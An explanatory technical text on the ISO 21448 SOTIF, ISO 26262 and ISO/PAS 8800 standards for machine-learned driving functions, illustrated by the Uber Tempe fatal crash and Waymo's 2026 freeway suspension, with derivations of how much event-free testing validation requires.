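Under Clause 6, the manufacturer identifies hazards, evaluates their risk and sets acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. ISO suggests deriving a criterion from accident statistics or from something drivers already cope with. For instance, a manufacturer could compare an unwanted steering correction to a gust of side wind.

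Clause 7 deals with potential insufficiencies and triggering conditions. It has separate headings for planning algorithms, for sensors and actuators, and for foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer estimates whether the system's response to each triggering condition is acceptable. If it is not, Clause 8 offers several kinds of modification:

- Change the system. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, mention more accurate sensors and additional ones. A developer could also retrain the network.
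- Restrict the function, for example by excluding night driving from the ODD.
- Hand control back to the driver.
- Make misuse less likely or detect it, for example with a camera that watches the driver.

The manufacturer then updates the specification from Clause 5 and repeats the analysis. Later clauses cover evaluating known and unknown scenarios and setting validation targets.

Narrowing the ODD is attractive for a learned component because nobody has to understand or change the weights. But the vehicle must then detect when it has left the ODD, which may require another learned component. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses such a case, in which a car is meant to offer hands-off driving only on motorways, but its perception software mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway.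 The driver accepts the offer, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm rate this hazard under both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The ISO 26262 grade depends on severity, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. Here the situation is rare and the driver can normally cope, so the hazard falls below A, the lowest grade. ISO 21448 uses only severity and controllability at this stage. Both are above zero, so the manufacturer must assess the remaining risk. A team that looked only at the ISO 26262 grade could wrongly conclude that the network needs no safety analysis.

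### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph with an operator in the driver's seat. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the software did. ISO 21448 did not exist at the time of the crash and covers series-production vehicles, but its model closely fits the sequence of events.

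The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and from a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. Two design rules proved very important. The software discarded an object's previous positions whenever its classification changed. It also gave no goal to objects classed as "other", which it treated as stationary, or to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a pedestrian would cross, but only from their measured speed and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

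| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, from here on) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
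| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software recognised an emergency. Uber had worried that false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres, so it designed the software to delay braking for one second, without warning the operator, while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the strongest braking the software was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision. In that case, it was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, not to brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

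The software had detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. It could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase the braking by up to 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. The NTSB puts the car about 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of collision 3.9 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction then would have left ample room to stop.

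### Specification and performance at Tempe

The triggering condition was a person walking a bicycle across several lanes away from a crosswalk. It activated several insufficiencies:

| What the system did | Kind of insufficiency |
|---|---|
| Kept changing the object's class and never classified it as a pedestrian | Performance |
| Discarded previous positions at each change | Specification |
| Had no crossing goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk | Specification |
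| Held back braking for a second, then did not brake hard because a collision was unavoidable | Specification |

These insufficiencies probably depended on one another, and they look like what ISO 21448 calls multiple-point insufficiencies. With a stable and correct classification, the software might have predicted the crossing from the pedestrian's speed. If it had kept the pedestrian's earlier positions, the changes of class would have mattered less.

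The operator had been looking down towards a mobile phone. This fits ISO's description of indirect misuse, because the distraction kept the operator from correcting the software's error but did not cause that error. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor safeguards against inattention among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, which removed another chance to prevent or soften the collision.

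Uber's later changes correspond closely to the options in Clause 8. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its class changed, removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available again. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber restricted it to a much narrower ODD, a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph.

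Uber replayed the recorded sensor data through a newer version of the software, from September 2018. It reported that this version would have correctly classified the pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This result comes from Uber's own simulation. Because the newer version contained several changes, the result does not show which insufficiency mattered most, but it does suggest that the sensors had supplied enough information to avoid the crash.

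### Why full code coverage would not have helped

The vehicle reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The code that discarded an object's previous positions did what Uber had designed it to do. Any test in which an object changed class would have executed that code and exercised the data coupling between classification and path prediction. The test would have passed if the tester had taken the expected result from the design. The delay before braking also worked as designed, and a test based on that design would have passed too. Full MC/DC would have shown that each condition for starting the delay had an effect, but not that waiting a second was safe.

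Coverage could not have revealed the missing crossing goal either, because it only identifies existing code that the tests did not execute, and there was no code for that goal. If the classifier was a neural network, coverage would also have revealed little about the changing classifications, because almost any image or lidar scan would have executed most of the network's code. A team could have discovered all these weaknesses by testing what happened when somebody crossed the road with a bicycle away from a crosswalk, but they would have had to think of that scenario without help from a coverage report.

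One could also call discarding useful information a design mistake, which ISO 26262 already covers as a systematic fault. ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies this way, but it separates them because the remedies differ. The measures in ISO 26262, including its code coverage requirements, are for finding departures from the intended function, so they would not have led anyone to question Uber's rules.

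### Fault or insufficiency: four cases

For conventional components, asking whether something departed from the specification is usually enough to tell a fault from an insufficiency. A pedestrian detector makes this harder to decide:

| Case | Fault under ISO 26262 if | Insufficiency under ISO 21448 if |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled training images | The labels broke a requirement on the data | The labels met the requirement, but the remaining errors weakened the detector |
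| A rare appearance missing from the data | A requirement called for such images and nobody collected them | No requirement called for them |
| A rounding error after compression | The compressed network departs from its specified calculation | The calculation is as specified, but too coarse to find some people |
| A misleading pattern on clothing | No fault in either standard's sense | The pattern appears by chance |

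Suppose annotators failed to mark people who were sitting on the ground, and the network learned to ignore them. As with a systematic fault, the cause is a mistake made during development. However, the network accurately reflects its training data, and the inference code is correct. The weakness also behaves like a performance insufficiency, since it causes harm only when somebody is sitting in the road. The labelling is best treated as a process error to correct, and the weakness as an insufficiency to analyse. Correcting the labels and retraining may not remove the weakness, so the team would still have to test the detector on people sitting on the ground.

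A rare appearance is the clearest case of insufficiency among the four. If the training data contain nobody pushing a bicycle because nobody thought to include one, no one has departed from a plan. It is less clear whether this is an insufficiency of specification or of performance. ISO gives the example of an uncommon road sign that the specification omits, which makes the system's inability to handle it an insufficiency of specification. But a requirement to detect all pedestrians already covers a person pushing a bicycle, so failing to detect one could equally be a performance insufficiency.

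Compression often replaces a network's precise weights with small integers so that it fits a cheaper processor. If a sum overflows because a programmer chose the wrong number format, ISO 26262 applies as usual. If every calculation follows the compressed design but the detector now misses distant children, the design itself is insufficient. A limit on how far the compressed network's outputs may differ from the original's, like the one used for the helicopter weight estimator, helps to distinguish these cases. A difference above the limit suggests a departure from specification. If the detector misses a child while the difference is within the limit, either the limit was too generous or the original network was already weak.

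Which standard covers the clothing case depends on the wearer's intention. ISO excludes cybersecurity threats from ISO 21448 and assigns attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. A person who wears a pattern designed to hide them from cars might fall under ISO/SAE 21434, although they have not broken into any vehicle system. If someone else wears the same pattern because they like it, the pattern is an ordinary triggering condition. The camera image and the network's error are the same in both cases. ISO lists poor robustness to variations in sensor input among the causes of hazardous behaviour that ISO 21448 addresses, so a SOTIF team should analyse the weakness even if a security team handles deliberate attacks.

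### When the training data complete the specification

An engineer can tell an insufficiency of specification from a performance insufficiency by comparing what the system did with what the specification required. This is straightforward for a conventional radar. If the specification requires a range of 100 metres and the radar achieves it, but that range is too short for the road, the specification is insufficient. If the specification requires 150 metres and the radar cannot detect objects that far away in heavy rain, the performance is insufficient.

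The written requirement for a pedestrian detector is far from complete. It states that the detector must find pedestrians, but the training images largely determine what the network classifies as a pedestrian. In practice, the images are part of the specification and part of the means of meeting it. A gap in them can look like either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency, and the developer might respond to either by collecting more images.

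The Tempe crash shows how difficult the distinction can be. The changing classifications look like a limit on what the classifier could do, but the NTSB investigators' factual report attributes the failure to recognise the pedestrian partly to the location, and notes that the design did not consider jaywalkers. On that account, the misclassification itself began with the specification. The final report is harder to reconcile with this, because it describes how the software could predict a path for someone away from a crosswalk if it continued to classify them as a pedestrian.

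The distinction hardly affects the developer's responsibility, because ISO 21448 covers both kinds of insufficiency and the developer has to reduce the risk in either case. It matters more when choosing a remedy. More images may help a network trained on too few images of people with bicycles, but they would not have changed Uber's rule about previous positions.

### The reply in ISO/PAS 8800

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) is a publicly available specification, a less established kind of document than a full international standard. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 for their functional insufficiencies. Its scope is wider than ISO 21448's and includes, for example, an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance but does not need to interpret the vehicle's surroundings.

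Handling faults and insufficiencies in one process makes some borderline cases easier to deal with. Developers use the causal model in ISO/PAS 8800 to trace an insufficiency to its sources and to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce the risk. The specification also describes a life cycle for datasets. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that this includes a safety analysis of the data and two-way links between each safety requirement and the corresponding data requirements. A team that found the mislabelled images would have to deal with them within this life cycle, whether it called them a fault or an insufficiency.

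For incomplete specifications, the main remedy is to refine a vague requirement into measurable ones. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for a network that detects road signs. The team first defines the input space in two ways: the driving conditions the network must handle, and the technical properties of the images, such as their size and resolution. It then works out from the speed and braking of the vehicle how early it must detect a stop sign. The resulting requirements include these:

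- When a stop sign on the planned route is within 80 metres, the network must detect it in the correct place in 95% of frames.
- When there is no stop sign, the network must avoid reporting one with a probability above 99% per frame.
- The reported position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

Each refined requirement must trace back to a safety requirement on the AI system, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of an insufficiency. If the network misses a requirement, or meets it for only part of the input space, the team must report this to the people developing the rest of the vehicle, who can then compensate with another sensor or a narrower ODD. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires the team to assess differences between the development computers and the one in the car, which addresses the compression case.

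This largely restores the distinction between the two kinds of insufficiency. A network that detects signs in 90% of frames has a performance insufficiency. If a network meets all its requirements and the car still runs stop signs, the requirements are insufficient.

However, the distinction now depends on how well the team wrote the numerical requirements. Consecutive frames of the same sign look much alike, so a network could detect 19 signs out of 20 in every frame and always miss the twentieth. It would still meet the 95% requirement if each sign appeared in the same number of frames. If the missed signs were all partly hidden by leaves, the weakness would count as an insufficiency of specification, even though the network had failed to learn to recognise those signs. A separate requirement for partly hidden signs would make it a performance insufficiency, but someone would first have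 to suspect that leaves were a problem.

ISO acknowledges that AI applications vary too much, and the technology is changing too quickly, for it to set detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore focuses on how a project should build its own safety argument. It gives teams a better way to record and follow up the gaps they find in a specification, but no way to know when they have found every gap.

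### What ISO 21448 says about machine learning

ISO 21448 contains fairly little about machine learning. Its introduction lists three examples of causes of hazardous behaviour that it describes as particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning: failure to perceive the surroundings correctly, lack of robustness, and unexpected decisions by an algorithm. Annex D gives guidance on specific topics but is informative, so it adds no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on the concepts in section D.2 with specific guidance on writing safety requirements for machine learning, analysing the safety of learned components and producing evidence.

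A second edition of ISO 21448 is under way and will replace the 2022 edition. The project started on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. Work on a working draft began on 3 July 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. The project's published scope is still the same as the current edition's and does not mention machine learning.

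ISO is also developing its AI guidance separately. It marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026 and registered the first part of a planned ISO 8800 series in October. That part, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, will define the vocabulary and concepts for the series, which addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour due to "AI errors".

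## Unknown hazardous scenarios and how much testing is enough

A manufacturer can correct a weakness that someone has found, but it must also judge the risk from weaknesses that nobody has found yet. ISO 21448 therefore classifies driving scenarios by whether they can cause hazardous behaviour and whether the manufacturer knows about them. Patel and colleagues list the four resulting areas, which the examples apply to a pedestrian detector:

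| Area | Kind of scenario | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | An adult uses a crossing in daylight, and tests show that the car stops |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Somebody in dark clothing steps out at night, and tests show that the detector often misses them |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Somebody carries a large mirror across the road. Nobody has considered this, and the detector would miss them |
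| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | Somebody crosses on stilts. Nobody has considered this, but the detector would find them |

The aim is to reduce the risk from Areas 2 and 3 rather than the number of scenarios in them, because nobody can count the scenarios in Area 3 and one common scenario can cause more harm than a thousand rare ones. Discovering the problem with the mirror moves that scenario from Area 3 to Area 2. If the manufacturer then retrains the network or adds a radar, and the car handles the scenario safely, the scenario moves to Area 1.

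### Clauses 9 to 13

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, summarise how ISO 21448 organises this work:

- Clause 9, strategy: the manufacturer chooses test methods, sets validation targets and justifies both.
- Clause 10, known scenarios: testers check the sensors, the planning software and the whole vehicle in the potentially hazardous scenarios that earlier analysis identified.
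- Clause 11, unknown scenarios: the manufacturer shows that the remaining risk from Area 3 is acceptable. Recommended methods include exploring real roads and long-term tests with a fleet.
- Clause 12, release: reviewers examine all the results, and the manufacturer sets out its argument that the function is safe enough to release.
- Clause 13, operation: the manufacturer monitors vehicles in use, partly to check whether its estimate of the risk was accurate. ISO added this clause in the 2022 edition.

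These clauses leave manufacturers much freedom. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) found in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that the binding requirements appear only in short, abstract lists of objectives. Clauses 6, 7 and 9 allow a manufacturer to assess risk without numbers. ASAM, an automotive standards body, reviewed a late draft in *ISO 21448 SOTIF* and found that the draft did not explain how to combine simulation with test tracks and real driving.

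ISO 21448 nevertheless carries legal weight. According to Putze and colleagues, the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires assessors to be competent in the standard, and a German regulation accepts compliance with it as a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

### From accident statistics to a validation target

An acceptance criterion sets the level of risk that may remain, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres. A validation target is the amount of evidence needed to argue that the vehicle meets the criterion, such as a given number of hours without hazardous behaviour. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) reports that current methods rely heavily on databases of fatal accidents and studies of ordinary driving.

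An annex to ISO 21448 gives the example of an emergency braking system that brakes for no reason, causing the car behind to hit the vehicle. The criterion is that the system must not cause rear-end collisions more often than human drivers do. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the manufacturer calculates the accepted rate by dividing the distance that all vehicles in a country drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. If the vehicles drive 600 billion kilometres and have 300,000 rear-end collisions (invented figures), the accepted rate is one per 2 million kilometres. The manufacturer can make the accepted rate stricter with a safety factor.

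Most unwanted braking does not end in a collision, so the annex also converts the accepted rate of harm, A, into an accepted rate of the behaviour, R:

R = A / (P(E) · P(C) · P(S))

Here P(E) is the probability that the braking happens where it could cause harm, P(C) the probability that nobody can then prevent the harm, and P(S) the probability that the harm is severe enough to count. Suppose another car is close behind in one out of ten cases, its driver cannot stop in time in one out of five of those, and every resulting collision is severe enough to count. The product is 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.02, so the system can be allowed to brake for no reason once every 40,000 kilometres instead of once every 2 million.

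A factor of 50 needs as much scrutiny as the road test. The annex assumes that these probabilities are known from field data, but Putze and colleagues object that the probabilities can depend on the system. For example, a car that prefers motorways will more often have a lorry in front of it. They also note that when several kinds of hazardous behaviour can lead to the same injury, the manufacturer has to add up their contributions before comparing the total with the criterion.

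### How long to drive without an event

Suppose hazardous events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. Divide a test of T hours into n short intervals. The chance of an event in any one interval is about λT/n, so the chance of none in the whole test is about (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

P(no event in T hours) = e^(−λT)

Now let λ be the highest acceptable rate. A car with that rate or a worse one would finish the test without an event with a probability of at most e^(−λT). For a confidence level C, the manufacturer wants this probability to be no more than 1 − C:

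e^(−λT) = 1 − C

T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

If the accepted rate is one event in ten million hours and C is 95%, T is 3.0 divided by 10⁻⁷, or about 30 million hours. A thousand cars driving day and night would need almost three and a half years. The confidence level makes a considerable difference:

| Confidence | Event-free hours for one event in ten million hours |
|---|---|
| 67% | 11 million |
| 90% | 23 million |
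| 95% | 30 million |
| 99% | 46 million |

ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level, but Betschinske and colleagues report that its example uses 67%. At that level, a car that barely exceeds the accepted rate would pass the test one time in three.

A car that is safer than required can also fail the test. A car with half the accepted rate has only a 22% chance of getting through 30 million hours without an event, and one with a tenth of the accepted rate has a 74% chance. A manufacturer can plan a test that permits one event, but that test needs 47 million hours. The manufacturer has to decide this beforehand, because extending the test after seeing an event gives an inadequate car a second chance to pass by luck.

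Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the test distance and concluded that none can fully replace road testing. One of the more useful methods separates how often a dangerous situation arises from how often the system fails in it. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) describes this method, as does an annex to ISO 21448. Suppose road data show that a pedestrian steps out in front of the car at most once in 1,000 hours. To stay below one miss in ten million hours, the detector may then miss at most one such pedestrian in 10,000. To show this with 97.5% confidence, the manufacturer needs about 37,000 encounters without a miss. If the road estimate also has 97.5% confidence, the overall confidence is at least 95%.

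Collecting these encounters on the road would take 37 million hours, longer than the original test. The method saves time only if the encounters come from other sources, such as a test track, a simulator or older recordings, and they have to resemble the ones that customers' cars will have.

### Estimated and actual mileage

The best-known early estimate comes from Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, summarised in *Sharing the Road* (Clamann, 2018). They concluded in 2016 that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions or even billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries, which would have taken the fleets of the time tens and sometimes hundreds of years. If the accepted rate is one critical accident per 100 million miles, the formula gives a similar figure of 300 million miles without a critical accident for 95% confidence.

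Waymo's robotaxis have since driven almost that far without anyone at the wheel. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, published by Fortune in November 2026, reported that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, also gives the company's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

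This is much better evidence than anyone had in 2016. Injury crashes are common enough for 270 million miles to support a comparison with human drivers, although that mileage would fall slightly short of the 300 million needed for the rarer accidents. But Waymo collected these miles after it decided that its cars could drive without anyone at the wheel, so they could not have supported that decision. The total also combines different versions of the software and different kinds of road, whereas the formula assumes one unchanging system.

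### Representative routes and independent events

The calculation assumes that the test exposes the car to the same conditions as later use, in the same proportions. A manufacturer could choose difficult routes and correct for this by weighting the events. If streets near schools make up 2% of normal driving and 20% of the test, each event there counts as a tenth of an event. Betschinske and colleagues found no published road test that had applied this correction, and they doubt that anyone can describe a route fully enough to calculate the right weights.

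It is also unclear which features of a route matter for a learned detector, since the network may depend on something as incidental as background colour. Traffic also changes, so old recordings gradually become less relevant.

Failures are not independent if one set of roadworks causes every passing car to fail, which is likely when a whole fleet runs the same weights. Suppose failures come in groups of three. A rate of one failure per 10 million hours is then one group per 30 million hours, and the manufacturer needs 90 million failure-free hours to demonstrate it instead of 30 million. A manufacturer that has never seen a failure cannot know how large the groups would be.

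### Heavy tails

Even a representative test may meet only a small share of the dangerous situations that exist. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes this to the combination of rare critical events and the very large number of variables in a driving scene. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, gives an example of what follows. He compares two worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and tests the car for a billion miles in each:

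| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of the same kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds that appear in the test | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after engineers fix every kind seen | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

In the second world, the risk has what Koopman calls a heavy tail. Most of the risk comes from an enormous number of extremely rare situations, so fixing problems as they appear hardly helps. Doubling the distance between surprises would take about 69 billion miles of testing.

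The exposure formula still holds with a heavy tail, because it concerns the total rate of events, which is the same in both worlds. A billion miles measures that rate equally well in both. But with a heavy tail, the plan to reduce the rate by driving, finding faults and fixing them fails. A manufacturer in the second world could measure very accurately that its car is not safe enough and still have no practical way to improve it.

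It is less certain that real roads are like this, and Koopman himself puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. A manufacturer could look for evidence by counting the kinds of surprise that appear only once in its own records. In the first world there would be almost none, and in the second nearly all of the thousand or so surprises would be the only one of their kind. But somebody has to decide which surprises are of the same kind, and two neural network failures that look similar can have different causes.

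The example also assumes that each fix deals with one kind of surprise. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman accepts that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help. If each of the thousand fixes dealt with 50 kinds, half the surprises would disappear and the distance between surprises would double. Learned systems could be good at generalising in this way, since new training images can improve a network's response to many related scenes.

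In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman warns that retraining may not fix even the problem it was meant to fix. He cites a Wired report from March 2026 about a school district that tried without success to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. He suspects that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one network handles most of the task from sensors to steering, but he calls this speculation.

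### When the model changes

The rate λ applies to only one version of the car. Vaicenavicius and colleagues point out that changing most modules of an automated driving system would, in principle, require the manufacturer to repeat the whole road validation. If a thousand test cars drive day and night and the manufacturer retrains the network every month, the cars log about 730,000 hours on each version, or 2.4% of the 30 million required.

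With conventional software, an engineer can sometimes show that a change affects only one function. Retraining a neural network can alter every weight, so a version that recognises cyclists better may be worse at recognising wheelchairs. The helicopter team could require its deployed network to give nearly the same outputs as the original, but here the manufacturer wants retraining to change some outputs.

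Manufacturers can recover part of the earlier evidence by replaying recorded sensor data through the new version. Betschinske and colleagues describe this as common practice, but it works only if the sensors and their positions stay the same. A recording also cannot show how other drivers would have reacted if the new version had steered differently.

Bayesian statistics is another way to reuse evidence. The manufacturer expresses what it already believes about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called a prior, and updates it with the new test. With a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, the manufacturer still needs 30 million event-free hours. With Jeffreys' prior, a common choice that gives more weight to low rates, it needs only 19 million for the same car. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to include earlier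 experience, because even small software changes can cause large changes in behaviour.

### Methods for finding triggering conditions

Engineers can search for triggering conditions instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. They often begin with an ontology, a structured list of the things a road scene can contain and how they relate. They use it to write scenarios in words, such as "a pedestrian crosses from behind a parked van", then replace the words with ranges of speeds and distances, and then choose exact values for each test. An ontology helps engineers find combinations they would otherwise have missed, but it doesn't help them find things missing from the list.

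A simulator can run large numbers of these scenarios. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method by de Gelder and others that estimates how often each scenario occurs per hour of driving, simulates the car's response, and adds up the expected accidents. One conclusion of its case study was that more research is needed to identify the relevant scenarios. Such methods also assume that the car behaves similarly at values between those tested, but other researchers have shown that this is not always true. Neural networks are an obvious concern, because a driving network steered into a guardrail when Pei and colleagues slightly darkened the picture.

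Search methods use the results so far to choose the next simulation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to find the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure, such as a collision. The events can include sensor noise and the movements of other vehicles. A search can find a dangerous combination that nobody suggested, so Koopman was slightly too harsh when he dismissed simulation in his 2018 slides because it "only tests things you have thought of". However, a search cannot find a trigger that the simulator does not model.

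Extreme value analysis uses near misses from real driving to estimate how often collisions would occur. Engineers record a measure such as the smallest distance to another road user, fit a statistical distribution to the most extreme values, and extrapolate to a distance of zero. In studies by Åsljung and others, the resulting estimates agreed with accident statistics and required much less driving than an event-free test, but they were sensitive to the choice of measure. The method is more doubtful for a learned detector, which may detect people reliably in thousands of close encounters and then miss one completely, with no series of increasingly near misses to extrapolate from.

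A network's estimate of its own uncertainty can also help. If its confidence in an image is low, a person can examine the image without knowing beforehand what makes it difficult. But Koopman notes that learned models tend to be overconfident in the unusual situations where they are wrong.

People can often name a trigger once they have seen the failure. Koopman's slides show detectors missing a person beside a light pole and another in front of a dark vehicle. His team also found that an early perception system had trouble with people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction sites. Testers can find such triggers without predicting them, but only if they have the images and notice the errors.

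Engineers may never identify some other triggers. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that a rare case can be a driving situation or just a particular combination of pixels in one part of an image. Engineers cannot anticipate all such cases, but under ISO 21448 the manufacturer should still determine how much they add to the remaining risk. Representative road driving includes these cases as often as they occur in normal use, and testers can count the resulting failures without knowing their causes. It is therefore the best available evidence about unidentified triggers, but it gives only their combined rate and does not help engineers remove them.

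### Waymo's freeway suspension

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The company stopped its freeway rides in every other market the same day (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Waymo said the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

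By then, closed work zones were no longer an unknown hazard. The DMV mentioned similar incidents on 18 May. According to Potter, Waymo paused freeway rides that month, filed a federal recall report in June that described more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones, and later resumed service. In ISO 21448's terms, driving on public roads had already moved the scenario from Area 3 to Area 2. The later failure was in the Clause 13 step of evaluating and resolving a problem found in operation, since the DMV concluded that earlier corrective measures had not worked.

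Neither Waymo nor the DMV has publicly explained the technical cause. Potter describes the May recall as "tied to construction zone detection", but this does not establish that the cars failed to detect the cones or signs. They may have detected them and misidentified which lane was closed, relied on an outdated map, or followed a planning rule that did not suit the layout. Without knowing the cause, nobody outside the company can tell whether it was a performance or a specification insufficiency, or whether a neural network was responsible.

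The case also shows why a good average is not enough. Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes and the DMV's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety" can both be correct, because entries into work zones are too rare to affect the average much but put construction workers in particular danger. As Putze and colleagues quote it, ISO 21448 addresses this by requiring both that the remaining risk meet the acceptance criteria and that no known scenario could create an unreasonable risk "for specific road users".

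The DMV will lift the restriction once Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. The exposure formula gives a sense of how much evidence this might take. To show with 95% confidence that a car enters a freeway closure in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters, Waymo would need about 3,000 representative encounters without an entry, all with the same software version.

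## Using each standard outside its own industry

A carmaker that follows ISO 21448 still has to measure structural coverage, because ISO 26262 applies to the same software. ISO 26262 gives each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. Part 6, which covers software, recommends these measures for tests of individual units:

| Measure | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
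| Statement coverage | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Branch coverage | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| MC/DC | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |

*Assisted Coverage Closure* (2015) defines branch coverage as exercising every outcome of every branch, which is close to DO-178C's decision coverage. Qt, which sells testing tools, explains in *Statement Coverage* that statement coverage drops to "recommended" at the higher levels because stricter measures replace it.

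The reason for measuring coverage is also familiar. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) quotes the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which uses coverage to evaluate how complete the tests are and to demonstrate that there is no unintended functionality. If coverage is insufficient, the developer must add tests or give a rationale. The clause doesn't specify what percentage is sufficient.

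These recommendations don't cover some dangerous functions. In the rating table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, even a hazard that can cause life-threatening injuries is rated below ASIL A if the situation is uncommon and simple to control. DO-178C does not lower software levels on those grounds.

For a pedestrian detector, the coverage measures in ISO 26262 have the same weakness as those in DO-178C, because a few images cover the inference code but show little about the weights. ISO 21448 does not fix this. Salay and Czarnecki observed that the draft they saw dealt with performance limits in the hazard analysis and in vehicle tests, but had no software requirements comparable to Part 6 of ISO 26262. A carmaker therefore has an uninformative coverage figure and separate evidence about how the vehicle behaves in known and unknown scenarios.

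### Which ISO 26262 methods suit machine learning

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined the 75 software techniques they counted in Part 6 of the 2011 edition. They assumed that developers would use machine learning only inside individual units and connect the units with ordinary code. They sorted the 34 unit-level techniques into three groups:

- Directly applicable, such as testing boundary values, or injecting faults by randomly changing weights.
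- Applicable after adaptation, such as a walk-through, in which people read the implementation step by step.
- Not applicable, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes.

About 40% of the techniques were not applicable. This figure is easy to misread, because it counts a naming rule and a test method equally. Salay and Czarnecki's 2018 report is more informative. It counts 83 methods, gives the highly recommended ones double weight, and calculates how much of the verification and testing would remain under two conditions:

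| Condition | Verification remaining | Testing remaining |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

An image network usually has both problems, and the report gives no figure for that combination.

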